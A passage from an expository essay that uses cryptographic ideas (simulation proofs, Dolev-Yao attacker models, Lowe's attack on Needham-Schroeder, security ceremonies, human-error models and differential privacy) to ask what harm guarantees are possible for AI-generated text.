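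Lindell explains how to prove this with a simulator, a procedure that imitates the eavesdropper's situation without having the real ciphertext. The simulator receives the length of the message and the eavesdropper's auxiliary information, meaning anything the eavesdropper has learned from other sources. It generates a key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length and gives the result to the eavesdropper. Then it outputs whatever the eavesdropper concludes.

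If the eavesdropper did noticeably worse with the encrypted zeros than with the real ciphertext, that difference could be used to tell the two apart and win the left-or-right game. So the simulator must do almost as well as the eavesdropper. The proof allows the eavesdropper to already know anything about the patient, because the simulator gets the same auxiliary information. The encrypted zeros would not fool the patient, who has the real key and would see that the message was wrong.

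Bellare and Rogaway describe ideal encryption as an angel who carries the message from sender to receiver while the attacker sees nothing. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, uses a similar ideal to study many protocols running together. Some protocols are secure on their own but fail when an attacker coordinates attacks on two copies at once. Canetti adds an "environment", which stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and human users. The environment chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker throughout. It then guesses whether it interacted with the real protocol or with an ideal process run by an incorruptible third party. Canetti calls a protocol universally composable if every attack on it has a counterpart in the ideal process that no feasible environment can distinguish from the real attack. Such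 a protocol stays secure when it runs alongside any number of others.

Canetti's guarantee holds for every feasible environment, so it covers every kind of human user. It is still meaningful because it is relative: it limits how much more harm happens than in a stated comparison case. Suppose a patient's family member would turn violent on hearing the test result. They hear the same result whether the hospital uses the real protocol or the incorruptible third party, so the violence counts equally on both sides of the comparison.

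### A secret, and problems that are hard without it

These guarantees depend on a secret that separates the honest user from the attacker, a narrow winning condition inside the system, a baseline, a hardness assumption and an adjustable security parameter. The one-time pad needs the secret but not the hardness assumption.

Without the secret key, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the same string of digits that the patient can read. Shannon described how a cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader. AI text is in the same position, since no one needs a key to read it. A person with a headache and a person planning an overdose can read the same paragraph about painkillers.

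A provider could bring back a secret by giving detailed advice about doses only to pharmacists with a password. But the provider would know only who is asking, not what that person will do with the answer, so the reader class would still include the worst-case pharmacist.

A hardness assumption lets a short secret replace a long one. The patient can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second, and if the assumption holds, an eavesdropper without the key cannot decrypt it in any realistic amount of time. Nobody has proved such an assumption, so confidence in it has to rest on something other than proof. A similar argument for the painkiller paragraph would have to show that anyone who can do harm with the text can also solve a problem that experts cannot, but taking too many tablets requires no such ability. Other kinds of misuse, such as making a pathogen, include difficult steps, and a text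 that helps with only the easy ones may leave a misuser stuck. Without a secret, though, the difficult steps are just as hard for an honest scientist with the same skills and equipment.

### What counts as winning

In the left-or-right game, the referee decides who won by comparing the attacker's guess with a coin toss, both of which are inside the system. But whether a paragraph did harm depends on what its readers do afterwards, outside the system.

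The narrow winning condition also allows encryption to be useful. A hospital can pass the left-or-right test by never sending anything, which gives the attacker nothing to work with, but it can also pass by using a good cipher, which delivers every word. Bellare and Rogaway's definition of an encryption scheme requires that decrypting any ciphertext with the right key give back the original message. Because security depends on what people learn without the key and usefulness depends on what the recipient learns with it, a designer can improve either without giving up the other.

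Encryption delivers the whole plaintext to its recipient and does not guarantee anything about what the recipient does next. If the message were a recipe for poison and the recipient used it to poison someone, they would not have broken the cipher, and the security proof would still be correct. A harm bound for AI text, however, has to cover what the recipient does after reading it.

Bellare and Rogaway acknowledge that their definition is a little too demanding, since it classes some ciphers as insecure because of leaks that would hardly matter in real life. They see no harm in that, which is reasonable for encryption because the patient still gets every message. But every unnecessary prohibition on AI text takes away something an honest reader could have used.

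Some narrow winning conditions do make sense for a chatbot. For example, an attacker might win by extracting another patient's records, and a referee could check whether that had happened. Cryptographers have methods for dealing with recipients who try to learn more than they should, but those methods protect what the system withholds and don't limit what people do with its answers.

### The baseline for AI text

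The baseline is how well an attacker could do using only what it already knew. Seeing the ciphertext gives it almost no improvement over that baseline, because a simulator that doesn't know the message can produce a convincing substitute for the ciphertext. Readers of AI text, by contrast, can tell whether they received a paragraph or nothing, and can act differently.

If a designer applied the cryptographic standard to AI text, a paragraph would be allowed only if it let readers do nothing they couldn't have done without it. It could not tell patients the maximum dose unless they could already have worked it out or looked it up. The standard suits ciphertext, which should give an eavesdropper no help, but not an answer to a patient who is hoping for help.

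A different comparison case gives a better result. Suppose the AI's paragraph repeats, word for word, the leaflet in the box of tablets, which the reader would otherwise have read. Even a reader who commits the worst act on seeing that exact text would do so in both cases, so the AI's paragraph adds no harm. This is a relative guarantee like Canetti's, and it needs no assumptions about how readers respond. But it covers only words that the reader would have seen anyway. It doesn't cover someone who asks the AI because they have lost the leaflet and who would not have found another copy.

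### The price of more security

Adding ten bits to a key divides a key-guesser's chance of success by 1,024, because each bit doubles the number of possible keys. The work of encrypting grows slowly, so the hospital needs only ten more random bits and perhaps a slightly slower cipher. For the attacker who can test 2^80 keys, moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key lowers the chance of success from 2^−48 to 2^−176.

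An AI system's operator can also adjust settings such as how readily it refuses to answer. But if the system cannot tell patients from misusers, cutting misuse of the paragraph by a factor of 1,024 means answering only one in 1,024 of the patients with headaches. A more selective system could do much better, but it would need information to tell the patient from the poisoner, a role the key plays in encryption by distinguishing the patient from the eavesdropper.

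## What does the Dolev-Yao attacker leave out?

A good cipher stops an eavesdropper from reading the hospital's message, but the hospital also has to know that the message is going to the patient. Computers establish this with a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages. An attacker can defeat a badly designed protocol without breaking its cipher, by replaying messages, redirecting them or posing as someone else.

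*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes a simple attack. Alice sends Bob a message encrypted with his public key. Anyone can encrypt with that key, but only Bob can decrypt the result. Bob confirms receipt by sending the same message back, encrypted for the named sender. A saboteur intercepts Alice's ciphertext and passes it to Bob under the saboteur's own name. Bob follows the protocol and returns the message encrypted for the saboteur, who can now read it.

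Alice and Bob can prevent this by putting the sender's name inside the encryption, and Dolev and Yao proved that the corrected protocol is secure. When they added a second layer of encryption, the protocol became breakable again. The saboteur takes Bob's reply, packages it as a new message and sends it to Alice, who removes a layer and returns the contents encrypted for the saboteur. After two such conversations, the saboteur has the plaintext. Dolev and Yao concluded that informal arguments about protocols are prone to error and proposed a mathematical model.

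### What the attacker can derive

The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network but can use cryptography only according to fixed rules. It can read, block, reroute and replay every message, and it has unlimited time. It can't guess a key, because no rule allows that.

Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, set out the modern form of the model, which is more general than the original. A message is a term, an expression built from names, keys and random numbers. Write (m, n) for two messages joined together and {m}k for m encrypted with the key k. The attacker's rules are:

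| If the attacker has | it can derive |
|---|---|
| m and n | (m, n) |
| (m, n) | m, and also n |
| m and k | {m}k |
| {m}k and the key that decrypts it | m |

Suppose the attacker has intercepted (k1, k2), (k3, a) and the ciphertext {n}(k1, k3), whose key is a pair. It splits the first message to get k1 and the second to get k3. It then joins them into (k1, k3) and decrypts the ciphertext to get n. If it had never seen k3, no sequence of these rules would produce n.

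The attacker can derive infinitely many messages, since it can pair a message with itself, pair the result with itself, and so on. A computer can still decide quickly whether a given message is among them. Cortier and Kremer prove that if the attacker can derive a message, it can do so using only pieces of that message and of the messages it started with. A program can therefore list those pieces, mark the ones the attacker has, and keep applying the rules until it can't mark any more. If there are N pieces, the program needs at most N rounds.

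The left-or-right game limits the attacker's computing time, whereas Dolev and Yao list the moves the attacker can make. If someone could write a similar list for what readers can get out of a text, a verifier might check a paragraph against that list.

### The dishonest pharmacy

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two parties confirm each other's identity. It uses nonces, random numbers that a party generates for a single run. Suppose the patient picks 417 and the hospital picks 902 (real nonces are far longer), and each already has the other's public key. The protocol then has three messages:

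1. The patient sends 417 and the patient's name, encrypted for the hospital.
2. The hospital sends back 417 and 902, encrypted for the patient.
3. The patient sends back 902, encrypted for the hospital.

When 417 comes back, the patient concludes that the hospital is at the other end, because only the hospital could have decrypted the first message. The hospital likewise concludes that it is talking to the patient when 902 comes back, since only the patient could have decrypted the second message.

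The hospital's conclusion is wrong, as Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed. The attack starts when the patient contacts someone dishonest, such as an online pharmacy, in the ordinary way. The pharmacy then runs the protocol with the hospital at the same time, posing as the patient:

| Step | Sender | Recipient | Contents | Encrypted for |
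|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient | Pharmacy | 417, patient's name | Pharmacy |
| 2 | Pharmacy, posing as the patient | Hospital | 417, patient's name | Hospital |
| 3 | Hospital | Patient, but the pharmacy intercepts it | 417, 902 | Patient |
| 4 | Pharmacy | Patient | The ciphertext from step 3 | Patient |
| 5 | Patient | Pharmacy | 902 | Pharmacy |
| 6 | Pharmacy, posing as the patient | Hospital | 902 | Hospital |

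The pharmacy can't decrypt the message it intercepts in step 3, so it gets the patient to do it. The patient is waiting for a reply that contains 417, and the message in step 4 contains it. The patient can't tell that the hospital, not the pharmacy, chose 902, and sends 902 back encrypted for the pharmacy. By step 6 the hospital believes it has a session with the patient. Lowe pointed out that if the deceived party were a bank that accepted the two nonces as proof of identity, the intruder could order a transfer of £1,000 from the victim's account.

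Every step obeys the attacker's rules. The pharmacy decrypts only messages encrypted for itself, and it forwards the one it can't read.

The attack needs a dishonest insider. If the patient and the hospital talk only to honest parties, nobody encrypts anything with the pharmacy's key, so the pharmacy can't decrypt what it intercepts and learns neither nonce. Needham and Schroeder designed the protocol for parties who "choose to communicate securely", and Cortier and Kremer grant that one can dispute whether Lowe's discovery counts as an attack under that assumption. They add that the assumption is no longer reasonable, because computers run malware and people connect to malicious servers. Dolev and Yao had already assumed in 1983 that the saboteur is a legitimate user whom others might contact. Whether the three-message protocol is secure therefore depends on whether the adversary model includes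 dishonest insiders.

In Lowe's repair, the hospital includes its own name with the two nonces in the second message. When the pharmacy forwards that message in step 4, the patient finds the hospital's name where the pharmacy's should be, and stops. The pharmacy can't change the name because it can't open the ciphertext.

### Letting a program search

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe searched for attacks with FDR, a model checker that works through the possible behaviours of a system and looks for one that breaks a specification. Lowe modelled an honest initiator, an honest responder and the most general intruder the rules allow, and checked whether the responder could ever accept a session that the initiator had not begun. FDR found the six-step attack in a protocol that had been public for 17 years, and for which an earlier paper had offered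 a proof of correctness.

FDR found no attack on the repaired version, but it had checked only a small system in which each honest party could run the protocol once. A larger system might allow attacks that the small one did not. Lowe therefore proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one, which extended FDR's result to systems of every size.

Two widely used tools, ProVerif and Tamarin, analyse protocols without fixing the number of sessions. Cortier and Kremer explain that no program can decide every such case, so a tool may run forever without an answer. ProVerif translates the protocol and the attacker's abilities into logical rules of the form "if the attacker has these messages, it can get that one" and looks for a chain of rules that would give the attacker the secret.

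Such methods have revealed flaws in products and standards that people relied on. Cortier and Kremer describe one in Google's single sign-on system, which let people log in once and use several services. A dishonest service could impersonate any of its users at another service, much as the pharmacy impersonates the patient. Other researchers used automated tools to find flaws in an international authentication standard, which its publishers then revised. Such tools also revealed previously unknown attacks on more than ten commercial security tokens.

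### When a symbolic proof covers real attackers

A real attacker sees bits and can do things to them that the four rules in the table don't cover, such as flipping a bit of the ciphertext to turn a positive test result into a negative one. A protocol could have a security proof based on those rules and still be vulnerable to this attack. Analysts can add rules for weaknesses they know about. Cortier and Kremer give the example of block cipher modes that let an attacker truncate an encrypted pair and keep a valid encryption of its first half. They also use equations for operations like bit-flipping, in which doing the same thing twice cancels out.

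An attacker may also learn something without deriving any new message. In an election where people vote 0 or 1, the attacker already knows both numbers, so secrecy depends on whether the attacker can tell a run in which a particular person votes 0 from a run in which that person votes 1. Cortier and Kremer therefore define two sequences of messages as equivalent if every test built from the allowed operations gives the same result on both.

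In 2000 Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway proved a theorem about when equivalence in a symbolic model guarantees security against every feasible eavesdropper. This guarantee is called computational soundness. In each symbolic message, they replace every ciphertext that the attacker can't open under the model's rules with a blank box. Two messages are equivalent if they then look the same, apart from the names of the keys. An encrypted "positive" and an encrypted "negative" both become a blank box, so they are equivalent. If each message also contains the key, the attacker can open the ciphertexts and see the different contents, so the messages are not equivalent.

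According to the theorem, if two symbolic messages are equivalent, no feasible attacker can tell the corresponding strings of bits apart with more than negligible advantage. The proof replaces the unreadable ciphertexts one at a time and shows that anyone who noticed a replacement could break the encryption. The theorem requires the encryption to hide how long a message is and whether two ciphertexts use the same key, which ordinary secure encryption need not do. The messages must also contain no key cycles, such as a key encrypted with itself. In the left-or-right game, the attacker chooses the messages but doesn't know the key, so it can't ask for an encryption of the key. Security in that game therefore doesn't show whether key cycles are safe.

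Abadi and Rogaway's result covered only attackers who eavesdrop. Later researchers extended it to attackers who alter traffic, under stronger assumptions about the encryption. A team can also avoid the symbolic model and use a tool that reasons about computational attackers directly, such as CryptoVerif. *Actor Network Procedures as Psi-calculi for Security Ceremonies* (Prisacariu, 2014) contrasts CryptoVerif with ProVerif.

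This theorem is the most instructive part of the theory for AI text. The list of rules looks like a drastic simplification, and on its own it would be only a guess about what attackers do. The theorem relates the rules to all feasible eavesdroppers, a much larger class, and states when the simplification is harmless.

### People as part of the protocol

The patient in Lowe's attack is a computer program that follows its instructions exactly. The real patient also has to choose a website, read a screen and type a password. In 2007, the security engineer Carl Ellison proposed analysing all of this together as a "ceremony", a protocol extended to include people, user interfaces and the physical objects people hand over. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) quotes Ellison's principle that a ceremony includes everything its protocol leaves out, and that designers can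 study those parts by similar methods.

Ellison's example concerns HTTPS, the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and a website. Radke, Boyd and colleagues reconstruct it step by step in *Ceremony Analysis*. An attacker sends the user a link that has the name of the user's bank but leads to the attacker's address. The browser displays only the name, which the user recognises and clicks. The browser then makes a secure connection to the attacker, who makes another to the bank and passes messages between the user and the bank, including the user's password. Both runs of HTTPS work correctly, and the user makes no mistake given what the screen shows.

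Browsers have since offered users more information, but that may not help much. Radke and colleagues asked people to log their security decisions during a week of web use, and report that nobody based a decision on the extra details that newer certificates provided. Most relied on the padlock symbol when dealing with banks and shops. At the time, the phone browser Opera Mini displayed a padlock even though its maker's servers decrypted the traffic on the way, so a user who had learned the symbol from other browsers would have misread it.

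Radke and colleagues also identify a weakness of the method. A ceremony is a protocol in one context of use, so each new context needs a new analysis, and analysts can't examine a use nobody has thought of yet. They contrast this with the ideal of provable security, in which a proof holds however people use the protocol. AI text is used in even more contexts than a smart card, and most of them begin after the system has finished writing.

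### A person who obeys anyone

In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016) built the first formal model of human error for protocol analysis. People in the model can send, receive, join and split messages, but they need a computer to encrypt anything. An infallible human follows the protocol exactly. An untrained human doesn't know the protocol and may do anything the model permits, including accepting any message from anyone and revealing anything they know to anyone.

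No protocol can keep a secret that an untrained human knows. Such a human can respond to a message in any way the model allows, including by revealing the secret when the attacker asks for it. The harm bound over all readers likewise always allows for the worst response.

Some other goals still hold. Basin and colleagues used Tamarin to compare six ways of logging in with the help of a phone, assuming that an attacker controls the user's computer but not the phone. One was Google 2-Step, in which the user enters a password and then a code sent by text message. They proved that this method authenticates even an untrained human, because the server accepts the login only after someone enters a fresh code sent to the user's phone.

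This guarantee requires only that the person did something after the server began and before it accepted the login. If a person reads the code to a fraudster over the phone, the fraudster's login satisfies the definition, whatever the person thought they were doing.

Authenticating a transaction is harder, because the server must know that a particular instruction, such as a bank transfer, came from the person. Several of the protocols don't specify how to do this, so Basin and colleagues extended them. They also introduced rule-based humans, who are untrained except that they never break certain rules. One such rule is to enter the password only on the phone. Another is to compare any transaction details that arrive with the details the person wrote down beforehand. The results for four designs were:

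| Design | How the person approves a transaction | Infallible human | Untrained human | Human who compares details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-Auth | Presses OK on the phone | Secure | Fails | Fails |
| MP-Auth with a verification code | Reads a code on the phone and types it in there | Secure | Fails | Secure |
| Google 2-Step, extended | Copies a code from the phone to the computer | Secure | Fails | Secure |
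| Phoolproof, extended | Enters the transaction on the phone | Secure | Secure | Secure |

In the first design, the attacker submits their own transaction, the phone displays it, and the person presses OK without looking. The rule about comparing details doesn't help, because it applies only to messages the person reads. The verification code forces the person to look at the display. An untrained human can still copy the code and ignore the amount next to it, so the design needs both the code and the rule.

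Phoolproof does better because the phone signs whatever the person enters, and the attacker can't forge the signature. But its goal is also narrow. If a fraudster talks someone into entering a transfer, the protocol correctly authenticates it, because the person did send that instruction. The goals that hold for untrained humans do so because they don't depend on why a person acted, but a harm bound for AI text has to account for that.

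The rules for humans restrict a class of people much as a designer would have to restrict a class of readers. Basin and colleagues chose rules that are simple enough to teach and that apply at every step of a protocol. They offer no evidence that people follow the rules, and they assume that a person who knows a rule never applies it wrongly. Yet they cite laboratory studies in which people missed fake websites after being told to look for them. Their results are therefore best read as conditional on people following the rules. A bank that wants this protocol to work has to get its customers to compare the details.

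They also describe the opposite approach, which starts from an infallible human and adds particular slips, such as skipping a check. They think a realistic model would combine the two approaches but warn that this would greatly increase the number of behaviours to analyse. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* proposes arranging combinations of human threats in a lattice, from fewer threats to more, and checking the security goals at each point. Analysts can then see how much misbehaviour a ceremony tolerates before a goal fails, which is more informative than a single worst-case verdict.

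### Mistakes without an attacker

In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) added human slips and removed the attacker altogether. They studied a reception kiosk designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. The kiosk greets visitors with an avatar that uses a language model. A visitor scans a booking code, the kiosk emails a link, and the visitor clicks it to receive an access code for the building.

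They call each kind of slip a mutation. A visitor can skip a step, add one, replace a message with another of the same type, or do steps in the wrong order. Software applies a mutation to the procedure and adjusts the kiosk's responses to fit. Tamarin then checks the altered version against three goals: only someone who has used the emailed link should get an access code, the code should match a valid booking, and a visitor should not be able to use two bookings at once.

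Each goal failed under some ordinary mistake. A visitor who clicked a link from a different booking got an access code for the wrong visit, and a booking system that didn't check for this might let them in. A visitor who scanned the booking code again instead of clicking the link received a second link, and the kiosk authenticated them even though they had done the steps out of order. A visitor with a double reservation could scan both codes, start two runs of the procedure and complete both.

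The result is less clear when a visitor mistakenly shows the code for another booking and uses it throughout. Every later message matches that code, and Quamara and Viganò write that Tamarin reports no attack, but their summary table lists the case as a failure. The table and the text also disagree about skipped steps. To catch the wrong code, they recommend that the kiosk compare the booking time with the time of day, a check that uses a fact about the visit that was not in the messages.

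Quamara and Viganò limit the human more tightly than Basin and colleagues do, since their visitor can't do anything outside the four mutations. This restriction lets them find specific failures that a designer can fix. They collected no data on how often visitors make these mistakes or whether they make others. They plan to add timing errors, such as using an expired link.

### A rule set for readers

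The four mutations fit the painkiller paragraph fairly well. A reader can skip the advice about when to see a doctor, add the tablets to a cold remedy that contains the same drug, replace the single dose with the daily maximum, or take the tablets first and read the paragraph later. A verifier could check for each of these and prompt a better paragraph, perhaps one that gives the dose in tablets and says how many hours to wait between doses. These checks would be useful, though they would not amount to a guarantee.

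A guarantee would require a complete list of inference rules, and it is unclear what that list would contain for readers. Logic and arithmetic supply many of the rules. If the paragraph gives a maximum of 4,000 milligrams a day and the box lists 500 milligrams a tablet, a reader can derive that the maximum is eight tablets a day. But a reader might also conclude that a drug sold without a prescription can't do much damage in any quantity, which doesn't follow from the text. A list of valid inferences would leave this reader out. A rule that lets readers conclude anything from any text would include them, but it would also include readers who commit the worst act whatever the text says.

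Background knowledge causes a different problem. A program can decide what the Dolev-Yao attacker derives because it needs to consider only pieces of the messages the attacker has. Readers bring in ideas that appear nowhere in the text. One may remember that a relative with liver disease had to avoid this drug, and another that a coworker takes twice the dose. To apply the same procedure to a reader, an analyst would have to add everything the reader knows to the starting messages.

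Protocol designers also fix what each message means. Basin and colleagues tag every value a person handles by type, so a password can't be mistaken for another kind of value, and they assume that people don't misinterpret the transactions they have noted down. In the kiosk study, a visitor can confuse one booking code with another but not with an email link. Ordinary language has no such tags. A reader with poor English might take "Take two every four hours" to mean two tablets or two packets, and it's hard to predict which confusions are possible.

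Persuasion is the hardest thing to fit into the Dolev-Yao model. The attacker is hostile from the start, and nothing it derives changes its goals. But a text can harm a victim by changing what they want or believe. In the model of Basin and colleagues, people may obey any instruction that no rule forbids, but no rule describes someone who refuses a request twice and gives in the third time, or who trusts a paragraph because it sounds like their doctor.

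An analyst could still write down rules for what readers can do with a text, as Dolev and Yao did for attackers in cryptography, and improve them as people found exceptions. Cryptographers also had a separate account of what real attackers can do, which is any feasible computation, and Abadi and Rogaway could test the rules against that account. For readers, the only comparably general class is every function from texts to actions, and no useful text would stay within a limit on harm for every function in that class.

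## What can be guaranteed when the recipient is the threat?

When a hospital publishes statistics about its patients, a medical researcher and a nosy insurer read the same table, and the researcher may work for the insurer. Encryption cannot give the researcher access while keeping the insurer out. Statistical databases are the closest precedent for AI text because in both cases the person the system has to serve may also be the attacker. Researchers have proved that one natural guarantee is impossible for such databases, but they have found a weaker one that holds for every recipient.

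### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* that Goldwasser and Micali later set almost the same standard for ciphertext. No useful database can meet Dalenius's standard, although ciphers can meet Goldwasser and Micali's.

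Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that a man smokes can now conclude that his risk of cancer is higher, even if he took no part in the study. Bassily, Groce and colleagues observe in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* that Dalenius's standard would therefore forbid researchers to reveal the link.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives an example in which a person's exact height is sensitive and a database provides the average heights of women of different nationalities. An attacker knows that a woman named Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but with the average from the database, the attacker can work out her exact height. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so she couldn't have prevented it by withholding her data.

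### How a useful answer unlocks a secret

Dwork and Naor proved that every useful database has this problem, under fairly mild conditions. In their proof, the published answers serve as a one-time pad that decrypts a secret in the attacker's auxiliary information.

Suppose the hospital is about to publish the exact number of positive tests among 10,000 patients. Nobody outside knows whether the number is odd or even, and the two are about equally likely. Someone who has seen the records writes the insurer a note about one patient, following this table:

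| Patient's result | Count of positive tests | Note to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Even | "Even means positive" |
| Positive | Odd | "Odd means positive" |
| Negative | Even | "Odd means positive" |
| Negative | Odd | "Even means positive" |

Both notes are equally likely whatever the patient's result, so the insurer learns nothing from the note alone. Once the hospital publishes the count, the insurer knows the result for certain.

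The general proof hides a longer secret in the same way:

1. Dwork and Naor write w for the answers that the database is supposed to provide, such as a table of illnesses by age group.
2. Someone with full access to the data picks a secret y that is ℓ bits long.
3. That person picks a random seed s and feeds s and w into a randomness extractor, a procedure that condenses unevenly random data into a shorter string r that is almost perfectly random.
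4. The attacker receives s and y ⊕ r as auxiliary information.
5. The attacker gets w from the database, computes r from w and s, and uses r to recover y.

They compare this attacker with someone who has the same auxiliary information but can't consult the database. The difference between their chances of naming a secret is at least:

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
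| γ | The chance that the database contains no secret of length ℓ | 0.01 |
| μ | The best chance of naming a secret from the published answers without any auxiliary information | 0.01 |
| ε | How far the extracted pad r can be from perfectly random | 0.000001 |
| 2^−ℓ | The chance that the secret itself gives away too much about w for the pad to be safe | 0.000001, for ℓ = 20 |

With these values the gap is about 0.98, because an attacker who can read the database succeeds at least 99% of the time, while one who cannot read it succeeds at most about 1%. The attack works even though the hospital has done its job well by ordinary standards. A small μ means that the published answers alone hardly ever expose anyone.

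The answers must be hard enough to guess in advance. Dwork and Naor measure this by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. Their condition requires 3ℓ bits plus a margin of 2 log₂(1/ε). For the sample values this is about 100 bits, as unpredictable as 100 tosses of a fair coin. A table with a few dozen counts could easily meet that requirement.

If the hospital adds random noise to its figures, the odd-or-even note becomes unreliable, because the published count may no longer have the same parity as the true one. Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which uses error-correcting codes to produce the same pad from any two sets of answers that are close enough. The writer of the note simulates the noisy database, extracts a pad from the result and hides the secret with it. The attacker reads slightly different figures and recovers the same pad. Noise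 heavy enough to prevent this also makes the figures too inaccurate to meet the proof's standard of usefulness. Limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't help either, because the attack takes little more computation than ordinary use of the database.

A database that publishes nothing, or only random digits, meets Dalenius's standard. Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this obstacle because a ciphertext isn't meant to be useful to an eavesdropper. Someone who knows the hospital's data can predict what a researcher will learn from the database and prepare a note to match. As Dwork explains, someone who knows only the message can't predict the ciphertext, so they have nothing to build a pad from.

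One could object that anyone able to write the insurer such a note could just tell the insurer the result, and Dwork and Naor grant that their attacker is arguably contrived. They intend the theorem to show that any discussion of disclosure has to deal with auxiliary information, which real attackers do have. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), describes how Latanya Sweeney identified people in hospital records that contained no names. She matched the birth date, sex and ZIP code in the records to those in public voter lists.

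The theorem also rules out saving an absolute guarantee for AI text by limiting the bound to sane readers. The bound over all readers failed because it included readers who commit the worst act on seeing a particular comma, but sane readers can cause it to fail too. Suppose a burglar has a note that reads, "The combination of the safe is the maximum daily dose in milligrams plus 217." The painkiller paragraph gives the combination to any such burglar who didn't already know the dose. This reader is rational, has an ordinary motive, and differs from other people only in having one odd piece of information. Any paragraph that tells readers something new could supply the missing fact for some such note.

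### Hiding the inputs but not the answer

In cryptography, secure function evaluation lets several parties who don't trust one another jointly compute a function of their private inputs. No party learns more about the others' inputs than it can deduce from the result.

Dwork and Naor point out that this guarantee is meaningless if the function itself is revealing. Suppose two hospitals use the protocol to add up their cases of a rare infection. Even if the protocol works as designed and reveals only the total, each hospital can subtract its own figure to get the other's.

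A company could use such a protocol to let a patient consult an AI system without revealing the system's inner workings or any other patient's records. The patient would still receive the paragraph with the maximum dose and could take too much. Secure function evaluation starts after people have chosen a function to compute. Dwork and Naor ask which functions people should compute, and designers of AI systems similarly face the question of which answers a system should give.

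### Differential privacy

Dwork and Frank McSherry responded to the impossibility proof by replacing the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Their definition, differential privacy, compares two databases D and D′ that are identical except that one includes one more person. Write K for the random procedure that produces the published answers. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers:

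P(K(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D′) is in S)

Here the hospital chooses ε, which is unrelated to the extractor error in the proof above. The inequality must hold whether D is the larger or the smaller database. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, one person's participation can make any set of answers at most about 10.5% more likely.

If ε were 0, adding or removing one patient could not affect the answers. Removing every patient, one at a time, could not affect them either. Nissim and colleagues conclude that such an analysis would have to ignore its data and would be useless. They suggest setting ε between about 0.001 and 1.

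The hospital can meet the definition for a count by adding noise from a two-sided exponential distribution. One patient changes the true count by at most 1, and Dwork shows that the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. Suppose the true count is 100 without a certain patient and 101 with them, and ignore rounding. The relative likelihood of publishing 103 is e^−0.3 without the patient and e^−0.2 with them, a ratio of e^0.1. No other published figure gives a larger ratio. The published count will be off by 10 on average, which makes it useless for a survey of 20 people but barely matters for one of 10,000. A table that sorts patients into separate groups needs no more noise per cell than a single count, since each patient falls into only one cell.

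The noise protects against attacks that compare exact answers. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes an analyst who asks how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether X has the trait. The database's operator could check for such pairs and refuse to answer, but Dwork and Roth warn that a refusal can also reveal information.

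Now suppose that without a patient's data there is a 1% chance that the hospital's figures will lead an insurer to refuse that patient cover. If the hospital includes the patient's data and uses ε = 0.1, the chance is at most:

1% × e^0.1 ≈ 1.11%

Nissim and colleagues give the example of Gertrude, who is 65, has a $100,000 life insurance policy and is thinking of joining a medical study. Even if she stays out, the study will show that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and her insurer, who knows she drinks coffee, will double her premium to $2,000. If she joins and the researchers use ε = 0.01, the premium can rise to at most about $2,020. The guarantee limits only the extra $20, since the first increase happens whether or not she joins. Joining can add at most about 1% to whatever the risk would be without her data, so a 3% risk could rise to at most 3.03%, and she can know this limit without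 knowing the baseline in advance.

The guarantee weakens each time a person takes part in another analysis. Two analyses with ε of 0.01 and 0.02 together count as one with ε of 0.03. Groups also get weaker protection, because removing c people can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^(cε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 2.7 for ten people and about 22,000 for a hundred. Dwork and Naor accept this because the database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

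### Why it covers every recipient

The definition of differential privacy concerns only the probabilities of the published answers and doesn't mention an attacker. It still limits what any recipient can do with those answers, because whatever someone computes from them is also differentially private, with the same ε. Gaboardi calls this property resilience to post-processing in the lecture slides *Differential Privacy*.

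The proof takes a few lines. Let r be any function from published answers to actions, and let T be any set of actions, such as all the ways of refusing someone insurance. Let S be the set of answers that lead r to an action in T. The recipient acts in T exactly when the published answer is in S, so:

P(action in T, with the patient's data) = P(answer in S, with the patient's data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, without it) = e^ε × P(action in T, without it)

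This argument holds for any function r. The recipient can have unlimited computing power, a copy of every other database in the world, or a note from someone who has seen the records, because all of these are part of r, and r is the same on both sides of the comparison. The argument also holds for a recipient who tosses coins before acting, since the inequality is true for every outcome of the tosses.

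These functions are the same as the readers in the widest reader class, so the guarantee holds for that whole class, even though an absolute bound on harm is vacuous there. For example, the class includes someone who commits the worst act whenever the published count is 103. One patient's data can make that person commit the act at most 1.105 times as often.

Differential privacy may protect Terry Gross less than she wants. The attacker can still work out her height to within the noise, because the average hardly depends on whether she is in the database. Differential privacy guarantees only that the attacker won't learn it from her own data.

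### The objection about related people

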